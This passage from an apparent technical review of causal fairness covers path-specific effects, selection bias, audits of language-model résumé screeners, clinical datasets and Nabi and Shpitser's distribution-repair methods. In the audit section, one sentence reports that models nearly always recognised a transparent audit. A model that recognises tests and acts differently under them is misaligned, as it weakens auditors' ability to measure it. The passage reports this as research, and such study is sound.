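A violation in any department would be evidence of a direct effect. Using the six largest departments, Bhadane and colleagues drew a million distributions that were plausible given the data, and none violated the inequality. They also prove that whenever the inequalities hold, the data could have come from a model with a direct effect or from one without, so they call the Berkeley case "undecidable" rather than fair.

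These data would have passed the test whatever admissions decisions Berkeley had made, even if it had rejected every woman. The sum cannot exceed 1 if no department attracts more than half of the applicants of either sex, and here the most popular department for each sex drew only about a third of that sex's applicants. The bounds on the controlled direct effects are also uninformative, since in every department they cover more than three-quarters of the range from −1 to 1. The usual conclusion that the university did not discriminate therefore depends on there being no important hidden common cause, and we cannot confirm that from the admissions records.

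### Who gets into the data

Records may also leave out people in a way that depends on the attribute. Suppose half of each racial group gives the police a serious reason to stop them, and the other half gives only a trivial one. Officers stop everyone who is black, but only those white people who give a serious reason. They then arrest 50% of people stopped for a serious reason and 10% of the rest, regardless of race. If the records omit the reason for the stop, they show an arrest rate of 30% for black people and 50% for white people, as though officers favoured black people after a stop.

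If officers instead added 20 percentage points to every black person's chance of arrest, the arrest rate would be 50% in both groups, and comparing the rates would not reveal the discrimination. In either case, the analyst sees only people whom the police stopped, and being stopped indicates something different about a person in each group.

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, make a similar point about who applies. Some of the men who applied to a law school might never have gone to college or taken the entrance test if they had been born female, especially in the 1950s, but the usual models imply that they would have resembled the women who applied. Someone who applies despite a severe disability may be exceptional and would probably have been an outstanding applicant without it, but the usual models would treat them as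 an average one.

Fawkes and colleagues argue that an analyst should therefore justify one of three claims:

- The data cover the whole population, as in a census.
- Selection does not depend on the attribute and features in a way that links them, as in a random sample.
- The dependence happens to balance out exactly, which is hard to argue for in practice.

They also found a way to show that selection has caused a problem, even assuming that sex is as good as random at birth. They applied it to Adult, a dataset on income from the US census that Nabi and Shpitser analyse, as does Chiappa. Women in the population are slightly less than half as likely as men to appear in it. For selection to be harmless, a woman with any given features would have to be about 2.1 times as likely to appear if she had been a man. But the dataset includes everyone in the census who meets certain conditions, such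 as working some hours and earning more than $100 a year. A woman who meets them already appears with probability 1, so her probability of appearing if she had been a man would have to be about 2.1, which is impossible.

The assumptions that would guarantee identification of the path-specific effects therefore fail in both analyses. The test does not measure the size or direction of the resulting errors. Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of this analysis because they think it unreasonable to treat race as randomly assigned, even in the whole population.

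## Direct effects measured in hiring and medicine

Despite these problems, several research groups have estimated direct or path-specific effects in hiring and healthcare since 2025. Some estimates concern a model's output, such as the score it gives a résumé, and others concern decisions people made or outcomes hospitals recorded. A finding about one of these does not imply the same about another, because a model can have a direct effect that is absent from its training data, and two groups can die at different rates even if doctors treat them alike.

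### Language models as résumé screeners

Yu and colleagues used PopResume, their dataset of 60,884 synthetic résumés, to estimate how an applicant's gender or race affects a model's score. The résumés are for nurses, school teachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. To build them, Yu and colleagues took combinations of gender, race, age, state and education from a US census survey, predicted years of experience from a second survey, and drew names from official statistics. So men and women in the dataset differ in qualifications roughly as real men and women in those jobs do.

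Each model received a job description and a résumé and returned a score from 0 to 100. In the causal graph, gender can affect the score directly or through two groups of mediators: resolving variables (education and experience) and proxies (name and state). Age and race are baseline covariates when gender is the attribute.

The natural indirect effect is then the sum of a qualification effect and a proxy effect, and the NDE includes neither. The size of each effect can depend on which group of mediators responds to the change of gender first. Yu and colleagues therefore calculate each effect twice, once with the other group of mediators at its baseline values and once after that group has responded, and take the average.

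These are some of the results for gender, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers favour men.

| Model and job | Total effect | NDE | Proxy effect | Qualification effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.03 (−0.17 to 0.11) | −0.88 (−1.23 to −0.55) | −0.78 (−1.20 to −0.32) | 1.63 (1.28 to 1.94) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school teachers | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.12) | 0.09 (−0.39 to 0.58) | 0.05 (−0.58 to 0.67) | 0.83 (0.39 to 1.28) |
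| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, accountants | 1.08 (0.90 to 1.26) | 5.25 (4.76 to 5.71) | −6.21 (−6.84 to −5.59) | 2.03 (1.52 to 2.55) |
| InternVL2-8B with photos, construction labourers | 7.16 (6.75 to 7.54) | 7.36 (6.94 to 7.78) | −0.39 (−0.50 to −0.27) | 0.19 (0.13 to 0.25) |

When GPT-4o-mini scores software developers, men gain 1.6 points over women through their qualifications and lose about as much in other ways. An auditor who compared only the average scores for men and women, adjusting for age and race, would find no gap. Yu and colleagues found direct and indirect effects cancelling like this in 6 of 120 combinations of model, job, résumé format and attribute.

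For school teachers, Llama scores men a point higher than women. Most of the gap seems to come from qualifications, which an employer might be able to defend. But the intervals for the effects of gender itself and of names both extend to about 0.6, so either could still account for a large part of the gap.

The Gemini result looks suspicious. The text résumés do not state the applicant's gender, and once we fix the state, education, experience and covariates, only the name still depends on it. An effect through the name should count as a proxy effect rather than a direct one, so the true NDE should be zero. Yet Yu and colleagues report a nonzero NDE in 49 of the 80 combinations without a photo, and conclude that the models infer gender or race from details such as names.

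A more likely explanation is that the method does not hold names fixed. To make estimation feasible, Yu and colleagues sorted first names into typically male, typically female and neutral ones, so men and women in the same category still have different names. Overlap is also poor, because few women have typically male names. These problems could explain Gemini's direct effect of 5.25 and proxy effect of −6.21. Their sum, −0.96, is probably more trustworthy, since mistakes in dividing an effect between the two cancel out. It is also closer to the effect an employer needs to know, the one that bypasses the qualifications.

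Photos can change the NDE because they show the applicant's gender and are not among the mediators. Without photos, InternVL2-8B's NDE for construction labourers was only 0.14. Adding photos noticeably increased the size of the NDE in 8 of 20 comparisons. In the tests on race, GPT-4o with photos had an NDE of 0.4 to 0.9 points against white applicants in four of the five jobs. The photos were synthetic and may have differed in other ways, such as hairstyle or glasses. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

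### Audits that change only the applicant's identity

Two later audits of language models found no clear bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, with applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Their method did detect disparities that they had planted to test it.

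*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that models did not reproduce the racial and sex disparities found in human pain assessment. The evidence is weaker for opioid decisions, where the intervals on six cases included differences of about 20 percentage points.

These results are compatible with those from PopResume. Swapping a name leaves qualifications unchanged, so it measures only one of the paths Yu and colleagues studied, and the models and prompts also differed. The assumption most likely to fail is that a model responds to a test as it would to a real application. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always identified a transparent audit as one. They also found that being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference they measured.

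Auditing a real recruitment process is harder. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) studies a public employment agency where software and human analysts both affect who is shortlisted. The records did not include qualifications, skills or experience, and 24% did not give the person's gender. The audit could therefore report gaps between groups, but it could not separate the effects of the applicant pool, the software and the analysts. Estimating an NDE that bypasses resolving variables such as qualifications requires data on those variables.

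### Oximeter readings and decisions about ventilation

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and it tends to overestimate the oxygen levels of people with dark skin. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, asked whether this error affects clinicians' decisions about whether to put patients on a ventilator and for how long. They used 37,222 intensive care admissions from hospitals across the US (the eICU database) and 4,897 from one hospital in Boston (MIMIC-IV).

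The NDE would not answer their question, because the path they suspect runs through a mediator. Let A be 1 for Black patients and 0 for White patients, W the laboratory results and vital signs after admission, and V the oxygen measurements. W can affect V, and both can affect the decision Y. Age, gender and earlier illness are covariates. The effect through the oxygen measurements is

mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(1, W(1), V(0, W(1)))

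In the second term, only a Black patient's oxygen measurements change, to what they would have been for a White patient with the same laboratory results and vital signs. The suspected bias does not include influence through W.

| | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on ventilation rate, percentage points | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Effect on duration of first ventilation, hours | 2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | 7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

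The oxygen measurements made little difference to who was ventilated, but Black patients spent longer on the ventilator because of them. Comparing ventilation rates alone would have been misleading, because most of the gap came from the mediators as a whole. Leaving out W, as an earlier study had done, exaggerated the effect through the oximeter and could reverse its sign. Race had no consistent direct effect on duration, since the NDE had opposite signs in the two databases.

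The intervals are narrow, but they cover only sampling error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is not identified if W and V have a hidden common cause. Such a cause seems quite likely. For example, a lung infection could lower a patient's blood oxygen and alter their laboratory results without showing up in measures of earlier illness.

V also includes the oxygen level from an arterial blood test, which is more accurate than the oximeter. Real differences in blood oxygen therefore count towards the effect along with the oximeter's errors. The study also covers only patients who had such a test. If a doctor decided not to order one because the oximeter reading was falsely high, the study would have missed a patient for whom the error mattered.

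### Deaths in intensive care

The decomposition made the most difference in a study of recorded deaths. In *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025) compared Indigenous with non-Indigenous patients in Australia (1,035,890 people) and African-American with White patients in Boston (38,844 people). Their mediators were chronic health, reason for admission and severity of illness. The covariates were age and sex, plus socioeconomic status in Australia. They did not classify any mediator as legitimate because they wanted to explain the gap, not judge a decision.

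The figures below are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean more deaths in the majority group. The direct effect is an average over minority patients.

| | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Spurious effect | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect effect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct effect | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Minority patients had worse observed outcomes in Australia and better ones in the US, but each of the three components of the gap has the same sign in both countries, and all were statistically significant. Minority patients were younger, by 13.6 years on average in Australia, which reduced their risk. Their worse chronic health and greater number of emergency admissions increased it. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, minority patients were less likely to die.

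Plečko and colleagues suspect that this direct effect reflects who gets into intensive care, and it should not be taken to mean that hospitals favour minority patients. People with poor access to a family doctor are more likely to end up in hospital with conditions that earlier treatment could have prevented, and these patients may be less ill than their records suggest. Indigenous Australians were nearly three times as likely as others to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but 14% less likely to do so for planned surgery. Across age groups and types of admission, the direct effect tended to be larger where Indigenous people had a higher relative risk of admission (correlation 0.45, interval 0.22 to 0.68).

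If they are right, the apparent advantage is a selection effect, like the one in the police-stop example, caused by worse care before admission. Classifying socioeconomic status as a covariate is also questionable. Being Indigenous in Australia probably affects income and neighbourhood, which would make part of the "spurious" effect indirect.

### Recorded diagnoses and the models trained on them

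Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Enabling Path-Specific Causal Fairness in Observational Health Data*, estimated the same effect for recorded diagnoses and for models that predict them. They studied four diseases in people already at risk, using records from a New York medical centre with about 5.3 million patients and, for schizophrenia, a Medicaid database of 25 million. The mediators were everything in a person's clinical record. The covariates were how often the person used healthcare and either race or sex, whichever was not the attribute being studied. Kashyap and colleagues chose which effects to reduce by considering the known disparities for each disease, rather than treating any part of the record as legitimate in advance.

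The table gives the NDE, in percentage points, that does not pass through the clinical record. The effect is for a change from women to men for the first two diseases and from White to Black patients for the others.

| Disease | Recorded diagnosis | Model's prediction | Prediction without race or sex as inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.3 (−0.3 to 0.4) | 7.3 (3.2 to 7.7) | 5.8 (1.7 to 6.2) |
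| Lupus | −0.2 (−0.2 to −0.1) | −3.8 (−4.7 to −2.5) | −8.9 (−9.4 to −7.7) |
| Type 2 diabetes | 1.4 (0.2 to 1.6) | 3.3 (2.7 to 5.0) | 4.7 (4.1 to 7.8) |
| Schizophrenia | 1.8 (0.5 to 3.1) | 12.0 (10.4 to 13.4) | 1.4 (−0.4 to 3.0) |

Kashyap and colleagues conclude that models trained without fairness constraints introduce unfairness that is not in the data. The last column is a reason to be cautious about this conclusion. A model that does not receive race or sex must give the same output when its other inputs stay the same, so its true NDE is zero, but the column's estimates are far from zero for three of the four diseases.

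This is probably because the estimates hold only part of the record fixed. Clinical records have hundreds of features, and Kashyap and colleagues kept those that best predicted the diagnosis. In simulations with 750 features and 100,000 patients, selecting features this way cut the average error in the NDE from 32% to 11%. With 10,000 patients, the error was still 46%. Only the schizophrenia estimate of 12 points passes the check, so it is more credible than the others.

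Even there, the model's predictions are not directly comparable with recorded diagnoses. Kashyap and colleagues converted the model's probabilities into yes-or-no predictions using a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms. For an uncommon disease, such a threshold usually flags many more people than are ever diagnosed. Suppose doctors diagnose 1% of one group and 1.2% of another, while a model flags 20% and 24%. The ratio is the same, but the gap grows from 0.2 to 4 percentage points. This could explain some of the rise from 1.8 to 12 points.

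*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a way to locate such differences more precisely, using the effect of race on monthly marijuana use as an example, with education and income as mediators. An analyst starts with national survey data and has a language model generate only the outcome, then the mediators as well, and finally the whole population. Comparing the effects at each stage shows which part of the model's output differs from the survey.

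For schizophrenia, the simple gap in the model's predictions understates the direct effect by about half. Under Kashyap and colleagues' definitions, the gap is the total effect plus the spurious effect, or 13.4 − 6.9 = 6.5 points. For recorded diagnoses, the gap is 1.9 points and the direct effect is 1.8, so an auditor who looked only at the diagnoses would have learned little from the decomposition.

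The weakest assumption is that race does not affect how often people use healthcare. Kashyap and colleagues describe healthcare use as a proxy for access to care and trust in it, both of which race could affect. If race does affect healthcare use, then healthcare use is a mediator, and part of the −6.9 points they attribute to confounding is an effect of race.

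## Repairing the distribution

A predictor trained on data that contain an unwanted effect will usually reproduce that effect, even without the attribute as an input. Nabi and Shpitser therefore alter the distribution that the predictor learns from. Their new distribution, p*, stays as close as possible to the original while making the effect absent or small. They describe p* as a hypothetical "fair world".

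### The closest distribution without the effect

"Close" here means having a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the observed distribution p and a candidate q, this is

D(p‖q) = Σ_z p(z) × log[p(z) / q(z)]

where z runs over every possible record, meaning every combination of values of the variables. The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same, and it grows as q makes the records that actually occur less probable. The repaired distribution p* is the q with the smallest divergence among those whose unwanted effect lies between two chosen bounds, ε_l and ε_u. Setting both bounds to the value for no effect (0 for a difference, 1 for an odds ratio) removes the effect entirely.

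We can work out p* for the hiring example, in which the NDE bypassing the qualification was −0.10. Suppose the groups are the same size and we require an NDE of exactly zero:

| | Observed | p* |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring rate, group 0 without the qualification | 0.200 | 0.174 |
| Hiring rate, group 0 with the qualification | 0.600 | 0.555 |
| Hiring rate, group 1 without the qualification | 0.100 | 0.107 |
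| Hiring rate, group 1 with the qualification | 0.500 | 0.572 |
| Share of group 0 with the qualification | 0.800 | 0.802 |

The employer in p* still penalises unqualified members of group 1, by 6.7 percentage points, but now favours qualified ones by 1.7 points. These effects cancel in the NDE because about four-fifths of group 0 is qualified. Most of the original NDE comes from qualified applicants, so changing their hiring rates removes it with the smallest change to the distribution.

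An employer who ignored group membership would also have an NDE of zero. If it hired at the overall rate for each level of qualification, it would hire 12.9% of unqualified and 56.2% of qualified applicants from either group. But the resulting distribution has a divergence from the data of 0.0061, compared with 0.0045 for p*, so the method selects p*. The name "fair world" therefore slightly overstates what p* represents. p* is the distribution closest to the data with an NDE within the bounds, and it need not resemble what would happen if the employer stopped discriminating.

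The choice of baseline matters here too. The NDE from 1 to 0 was 0.10 in the data and is still about 0.025 in p*, because we constrained only the NDE from 0 to 1. In this example, constraining both would make the groups' hiring rates equal at each level of qualification, as they would be if the employer ignored group membership.

The bounds can also require an effect instead of limiting one. Nabi and Shpitser suggest representing affirmative action in university admissions this way, with a lower bound that strengthens the influence of race along chosen paths, such as those through academic merit. The rest of the method stays the same.

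### The constrained likelihood

In practice, nobody knows p exactly, and there are too many variables to adjust every probability separately. Nabi and Shpitser therefore approximate p* by solving

maximise L(D; α) over α, subject to ε_l ≤ g(D; α) ≤ ε_u

Here D is the dataset, α is the list of coefficients in the statistical models, L is the likelihood (how probable the models make the data), and g is an estimator of the unwanted effect. The analyst goes through five steps:

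1. Draw the causal graph, choose the disallowed paths and check that the effect along them is identified.
2. Choose models for the variables. For an NDE these can include the outcome model, the mediator model and the attribute model.
3. Choose an estimator of the effect that uses some or all of these models.
4. Choose the bounds.
5. Search for the coefficients that make the data most probable, considering only those for which the estimated effect is within the bounds.

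Without the constraint, this would be ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting. Maximising the likelihood also minimises the divergence, as we can see by splitting the logarithm:

D(p‖q) = Σ_z p(z) log p(z) − Σ_z p(z) log q(z)

The first sum does not depend on q. The second is the average log-probability that q gives to a record, and dividing the log-likelihood by the number of records gives an estimate of it. Maximizing the likelihood therefore brings q as close as possible to p among the distributions that the models can represent.

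The search can be difficult because the estimated effect is usually a nonlinear combination of coefficients from several models. If the NDE estimate is biased, for example by a hidden common cause, the search will bring the biased estimate to zero and may leave the real effect in place.

### New cases come from the unrepaired world

Even when the search succeeds, Nabi and Shpitser reject using the hiring rate in p* for a given group, qualification and set of covariates as the prediction for a new applicant with those characteristics. New applicants come from p, where these characteristics may have a different distribution. In the hiring example, the penalty and the advantage cancel only for the mix of qualifications in p*, so they may not cancel for real applicants. Nabi and Shpitser criticise Zhang, Wu and Wu for repairing the training data without doing anything about new cases.

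Their solution is to predict only from the inputs, W, whose distribution the repair leaves unchanged. A new case's values of W could therefore equally well have come from p*. The prediction is the mean of Y given W under p*, which averages over the other inputs, weighting their values by their probability under p* given W.

The choice of estimator determines what goes into W. If the estimator uses a variable's model, the search may alter that model to satisfy the constraint, so the variable has to go. No estimator considered here models the baseline covariates C, so C always stays. The plug-in estimator uses the outcome and mediator models, which leaves A and C. With a tilde for quantities from the repaired models, the predictor is

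Ẽ[Y | A, C] = Σ_r Ẽ[Y | A, r, C] × P̃(r | A, C)

Inverse-probability weighting uses the attribute and mediator models, and the triply robust estimator uses all three. With either estimator, only C is left to condition on, so the predictor is Ẽ[Y | C], which averages over A as well as R.

This can discard a lot of useful information. The hiring example has no covariates, so after a repair with the plug-in estimator, the predictor would give 0.48 to everyone in group 0 and 0.34 to everyone in group 1, whatever their qualifications, even though qualifications were the one feature everybody agreed was fair to use. (p* has no direct effect on Y, but whether this predictor has one on Ŷ is a separate question.) With either of the other estimators, every applicant would get the same score.

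Nabi and Shpitser accept that they are "selectively ignoring some known information" about each new case. They consider this unavoidable because using the information as effectively as possible leads to discrimination. That is a good reason to ignore an applicant's race, but a weaker one for ignoring a qualification, which the method drops only because the estimator includes a model of it.

*Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2022) measured this drawback in a simulation with 5,000 people. It compared the three estimators with a fourth, "mixed" one, which uses the attribute and outcome models and so leaves R and C. The direct effect was 2.19 before the repair, which was required to bring it between −0.05 and 0.05.

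| Estimator in the constraint | Inputs the predictor keeps | Divergence from the data | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no repair) | A, R, C | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| Plug-in | A, C | 0.395 | 3.46 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | C | 0.101 | 5.01 |
| Mixed | R, C | 0.240 | 2.80 |
| Triply robust | C | 0.082 | 4.87 |

The triply robust estimator gives the distribution closest to the data but nearly the worst predictions. Nabi and colleagues prove that letting the search alter more of the distribution never increases the divergence, because it adds ways to satisfy the constraint. But each model the search may alter also adds an input that the predictor must average over. In this simulation, the mixed estimator gave the most accurate predictions of any repair, probably because the predictor could still use the mediator.

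### When repair means dropping the attribute

The method becomes much simpler if the outcome model is linear and has no interactions:

Y = w_0 + w_A·A + w_R·R + w_C·C

plus random noise. The NDE bypassing R is then w_A, so the constraint limits a single coefficient. Optimisers call this a box constraint, and standard software can handle it. If both bounds are zero, the repair amounts to leaving A out of the regression. The other models do not change, so the predictor can still use R.

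For a yes-or-no outcome, Nabi and Shpitser describe a similar shortcut. If the outcome model is logistic and some further assumptions hold, the NDE on the odds-ratio scale is approximately exp(θ_A), where θ_A is the attribute's coefficient. The odds ratio then stays between 0.95 and 1.05 if θ_A stays between about −0.05 and 0.05.

Dropping group membership, A, from the regression changes the remaining coefficients. In the hiring example, the qualification raises the chance of an offer by 40 percentage points in either group, but the estimate rises to 43 points when we refit without A. Group 0 has more qualified people and a higher hiring rate at each level of qualification, so the new coefficient includes part of that group's advantage. The indirect effect grows from −0.12 to −0.13. It now includes about a tenth of the direct effect that we removed, and the constraint does not apply to it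 because it follows the approved path.

Dropping A is equivalent to the repair only under these conditions. With interactions, the repaired outcome model can still depend on A, with effects of opposite sign that cancel, as in p* above. If the disallowed paths include a mediator, dropping A does not remove A's influence through that mediator.

### The 2018 experiments

Nabi and Shpitser demonstrated the method on two public datasets. The first was the Broward County data on COMPAS scores and reoffending. They used race, prior convictions, age and gender to predict whether African-American and Caucasian defendants would reoffend within two years, with prior convictions as the resolving variable.

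Before the repair, the NDE was an odds ratio of 1.3, meaning that a change of race from Caucasian to African-American raised the odds of reoffending by 30%. They required it to be between 0.95 and 1.05. They fitted the outcome model with Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. BART repeatedly proposes random changes to the trees, and their version rejected any change that took the NDE outside that range.

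| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 67.8% |
| NDE between 0.95 and 1.05 | 66.4% |
| Race dropped | 64.0% |

The repair cost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, and dropping race cost 3.8. This is the pattern we would expect if the constrained model could still use race in ways that cancel on average. Nabi and Shpitser give no margins of error, so the exact differences may not mean much. They also treated race as randomly assigned, which spared them from modelling it. The estimator then altered only the outcome model, and the predictor could presumably use every input without averaging. That may be why the cost was so small. (They also estimated an odds ratio of 2.1 for an approximation of the COMPAS score itself.)

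The second demonstration used Adult, the census dataset of 48,842 people, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Nabi and Shpitser imagined a bank using the prediction to choose loan applicants. The attribute was sex. They disallowed the direct path from sex to income and all paths through marital status, including those that continue through education, occupation, type of employer or working hours. They allowed sex to affect income through education and work along paths that don't pass through marital status.

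With a logistic model for income and linear models for the other variables, the logarithm of this effect is the sum, over the disallowed paths, of the product of each path's coefficients. The effect was an odds ratio of 3.16, so a woman's odds of a high income would be about three times as high if her sex, and the marital status that follows from it, were those of a man. The constraint again required an odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05.

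Accuracy fell from 82% to 72% with the repaired predictor, which used only sex, age and nationality and averaged over everything else, including education and occupation. About three-quarters of the people in the Adult dataset earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would have been slightly more accurate. Some loss is inevitable when we score a repaired predictor against unrepaired incomes, but an accuracy of 72% suggests that averaging over so many inputs leaves a predictor that few banks would use.

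Dropping sex from the inputs left accuracy at 82%, but the model could still use marital status, which is on a disallowed path.

### A repair that only appears to work

Nabi and Shpitser also tested what happens to the repair when the outcome model is wrong. They simulated 4,000 people with a randomly assigned attribute, two covariates and one mediator. The attribute interacted with all three in its effect on the outcome.

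Inverse-probability weighting, which does not use the outcome model, gave an NDE of 3.01. The triply robust estimator gave almost the same estimate for every outcome model tested, so choosing the model with the smallest prediction error would not affect the constraint.

They then used the plug-in estimator with an outcome model that left out most of the interactions, and got an NDE of 2.7. They constrained this estimate to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the search found coefficients that satisfied the constraint. But when they put the repaired outcome and mediator models into the triply robust estimator, the estimated NDE was 3.07. They concluded that the repair had only appeared to work.

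The conclusion is reasonable, but the 3.07 is weak evidence for it. The triply robust estimator corrects the models using the recorded outcomes, which still contain the original effect. If the attribute model is right and the repair has barely changed the mediator model, the estimator returns roughly the original NDE, no matter how good the outcome model is. In the hiring example, where all the models are correct, the same check on p* gives −0.10, the same value as before the repair.

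The gap between 2.7 and 3.01 is more informative because it shows that the plug-in estimator mismeasured the effect even before the repair. A value near zero after the repair therefore does not establish that the effect is gone. This is the better argument for Nabi and Shpitser's advice to avoid the plug-in estimator when developers tune the outcome model for accuracy.

### Turning the effect into a coefficient

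In *Optimal Training*, Nabi and colleagues try to remove two weaknesses of the 2018 method, the difficult search and the averaging. They address the search by rewriting the outcome model so that the unwanted effect is one of its coefficients, as in the linear case. Nabi and Shpitser had called this an open problem in 2018.

For the NDE bypassing R, the new form is

E[Y | A, R, C] = f(A, R, C) − f̄(A) + w_0 + w_A·A

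where

- f(A, R, C) = E[Y | A, R, C] − E[Y | A, R = 0, C = 0]
- f̄(A) = Σ_c Σ_r f(A, r, c) × P(r | A = 0, c) × P(c)

f describes how the outcome varies with R and C within each group, and f̄ is its average over the baseline mix of R and C. If we average the equation over that mix, f and f̄ cancel. By the mediation formula, the left side becomes the mean of Y(A, R(0)), and the right side is w_0 + w_A·A. Therefore w_0 is the mean of Y(0), and w_A is the NDE.

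Take the employer who penalises only the qualified members of group 1, with an NDE of −0.08. The hiring rate is 0.2 + 0.4R − 0.1AR, which gives

- f(A, R) = 0.4R − 0.1AR
- f̄(A) = 0.8 × (0.4 − 0.1A) = 0.32 − 0.08A
- w_0 = 0.52 and w_A = −0.08

To repair the model, we set w_A to zero. If we leave f as it is, the hiring rates in group 1 become 0.28 without the qualification and 0.58 with it, compared with 0.20 and 0.60 in group 0. The NDE is then 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × (−0.02) = 0. A real search would also re-estimate f. Because f still depends on A, setting w_A to zero is not the same as dropping the attribute.

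The same approach works for other path-specific effects, including the effect of sex in the Adult example, as long as the attribute has two values and the disallowed paths include the direct arrow from A to Y. The approach makes the search easier but does not make the models correct. The average f̄ depends on the mediator model, so if that model is wrong, w_A is no longer the true effect.

### Predicting without averaging

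To avoid averaging, Nabi and colleagues assume that the new cases arrive as a batch. For example, an employer might have job-performance scores for past applicants but only résumés for current ones. Their method treats the current applicants' scores as missing data and fits the models to all the applicants together, using the past applicants' scores to fit the outcome model. The predictor can then use each new applicant's own features. This requires the past and current applicants to come from the same distribution. If applicants arrive one at a time, the employer has to refit the models for each of them, and an applicant's predicted score can depend slightly on who else has applied.

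They also let the search alter the distribution of the covariates, which the 2018 method had left alone. There are usually too many covariates to model, so they give each person i a weight p_i, and the weights add up to 1. If m(C) is the direct effect among people with covariates C, the constraint becomes

Σ_i p_i × m(C_i) = 0

For given values of m, the best weights are

p_i = (1/n) × 1 / (1 + λ·m(C_i))

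where n is the number of people and λ is a number chosen to satisfy the constraint. Nabi and colleagues call this the hybrid method. It can be combined with the rewritten outcome model, though they describe their way of doing so as "somewhat heuristic".

They tested these methods on simulated data like that in the earlier table, with 20% of the outcomes missing. The divergences here are larger because they also cover the covariates.

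| Method | NDE in the fitted distribution | Divergence from the data | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 2.19 | 7.00 | 1.00 |
| 2018 method | 0.05 | 7.32 | 3.50 |
| Rewritten outcome model | 0.00 | 7.22 | 3.38 |
| Hybrid | 0.02 | 7.18 | 1.17 |
| Hybrid with rewritten outcome model | 0.00 | 7.23 | 1.57 |

Rewriting the outcome model barely improved the predictions, because the rewritten model still averaged over some inputs. The hybrid methods did not average over inputs, and they removed most of the error. In another simulation, with two mediators and a path-specific effect of 2.39, the error was 2.48 with the 2018 method, 1.91 with the rewritten model, and 1.13 with the hybrid.

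These gains may be partly illusory. Suppose an employer penalises older members of group 1 by 10 percentage points and favours younger ones by 5, and half of all applicants are older. The NDE is −0.025. The formula above gives λ = −5, which multiplies the weight of older applicants by 2/3 and that of younger ones by 4/3. Younger applicants then make up two-thirds of the population, and the NDE is (1/3) × (−0.10) + (2/3) × 0.05 = 0. The reweighting satisfies the constraint without changing any hiring rate, so a predictor fitted to the repaired distribution would treat every real applicant as before.

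The actual method can also change the hiring rates, but the simulation allows it to rely heavily on the weights. The direct effect in the simulation gets smaller as the covariate rises and changes sign at about 1.2, so giving more weight to people with high values reduces the average. The hybrid predictor's error is also so close to the unrepaired predictor's that it is very unlikely to have removed an effect of 2.19 from its predictions for the actual population. The original objection, that new cases come from p and not from p*, seems to apply to this method too. Nabi and Shpitser's 2018 solution discards too much information, but it does address the mismatch.

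### From predictions to decisions

*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2018) extends the repair to decisions. In one example, the staff of a child-welfare hotline decide after each call whether to send a caseworker. The agency controls its decisions but not what happens to the children afterwards, so the repair cannot alter the outcome model. Nabi and colleagues therefore use inverse-probability weighting and repair only the models for race and the resolving variables. They prove that the unfair effects on both decisions and outcomes are then zero, whatever decision rule the agency adopts.

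The guarantee holds only if race and the resolving variables follow the repaired models, but for real families they do not. The decision rule must therefore ignore each family's actual values for these variables. It can either average over the possible values or replace the actual ones with random draws from the repaired models. With random draws, two families in identical circumstances could get different decisions.

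Nabi and colleagues also applied the method to the COMPAS data, treating a score of 7 or more as a decision to jail someone before trial. They invented a measure of benefit that counts both the harm of jailing people and the harm of releasing those who reoffend. For most ways of weighing these harms, the racial gap in jailing was smaller under the fair rule than under the unconstrained rule. A gap remained because they allowed race to affect decisions through prior convictions.

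*Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) objects that this approach needs complex counterfactual calculations and relies on imagining a change in the attribute. It instead asks what a decision-maker can achieve with the available actions. For the hotline, that would mean comparing the outcomes of different rules for sending caseworkers, without first modeling a world in which race has no unfair effect.

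## Later methods and the cost of removing the effect

A predictor fitted to a repaired distribution either omits much of what we know about each applicant or makes predictions for new cases that come from a different distribution. Later methods leave the distribution as it is and change either the predictor's input features or its predictions.

### Correcting each person's features

Chiappa's method corrects each person's features with a fitted causal model. In the construction agency example, sex could legitimately affect the score only through the strength test, W, and not through the number of children, M. Suppose a woman has two children and scored 60 on the test. With the coefficients used earlier, the correction has four steps:

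1. Subtract the contributions of the known causes from M and W, which leaves her background terms.
2. Recompute M as if she were a man with the same background term. Being a woman adds 0.5 children on average, so M falls from 2 to 1.5.
3. Recompute W from the corrected M, but keep the effect of sex on strength. Each child lowers the result by 2, so W rises from 60 to 61.
4. Predict the score from the corrected M and W, and leave out the direct effect of sex.

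Her score rises by 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5 points, the size of the unfair effect. In a linear model, the corrected prediction for anyone outside the baseline group is the ordinary prediction minus the unfair effect. The corrected prediction still uses her own strength, whereas the 2018 predictor would have averaged over it.

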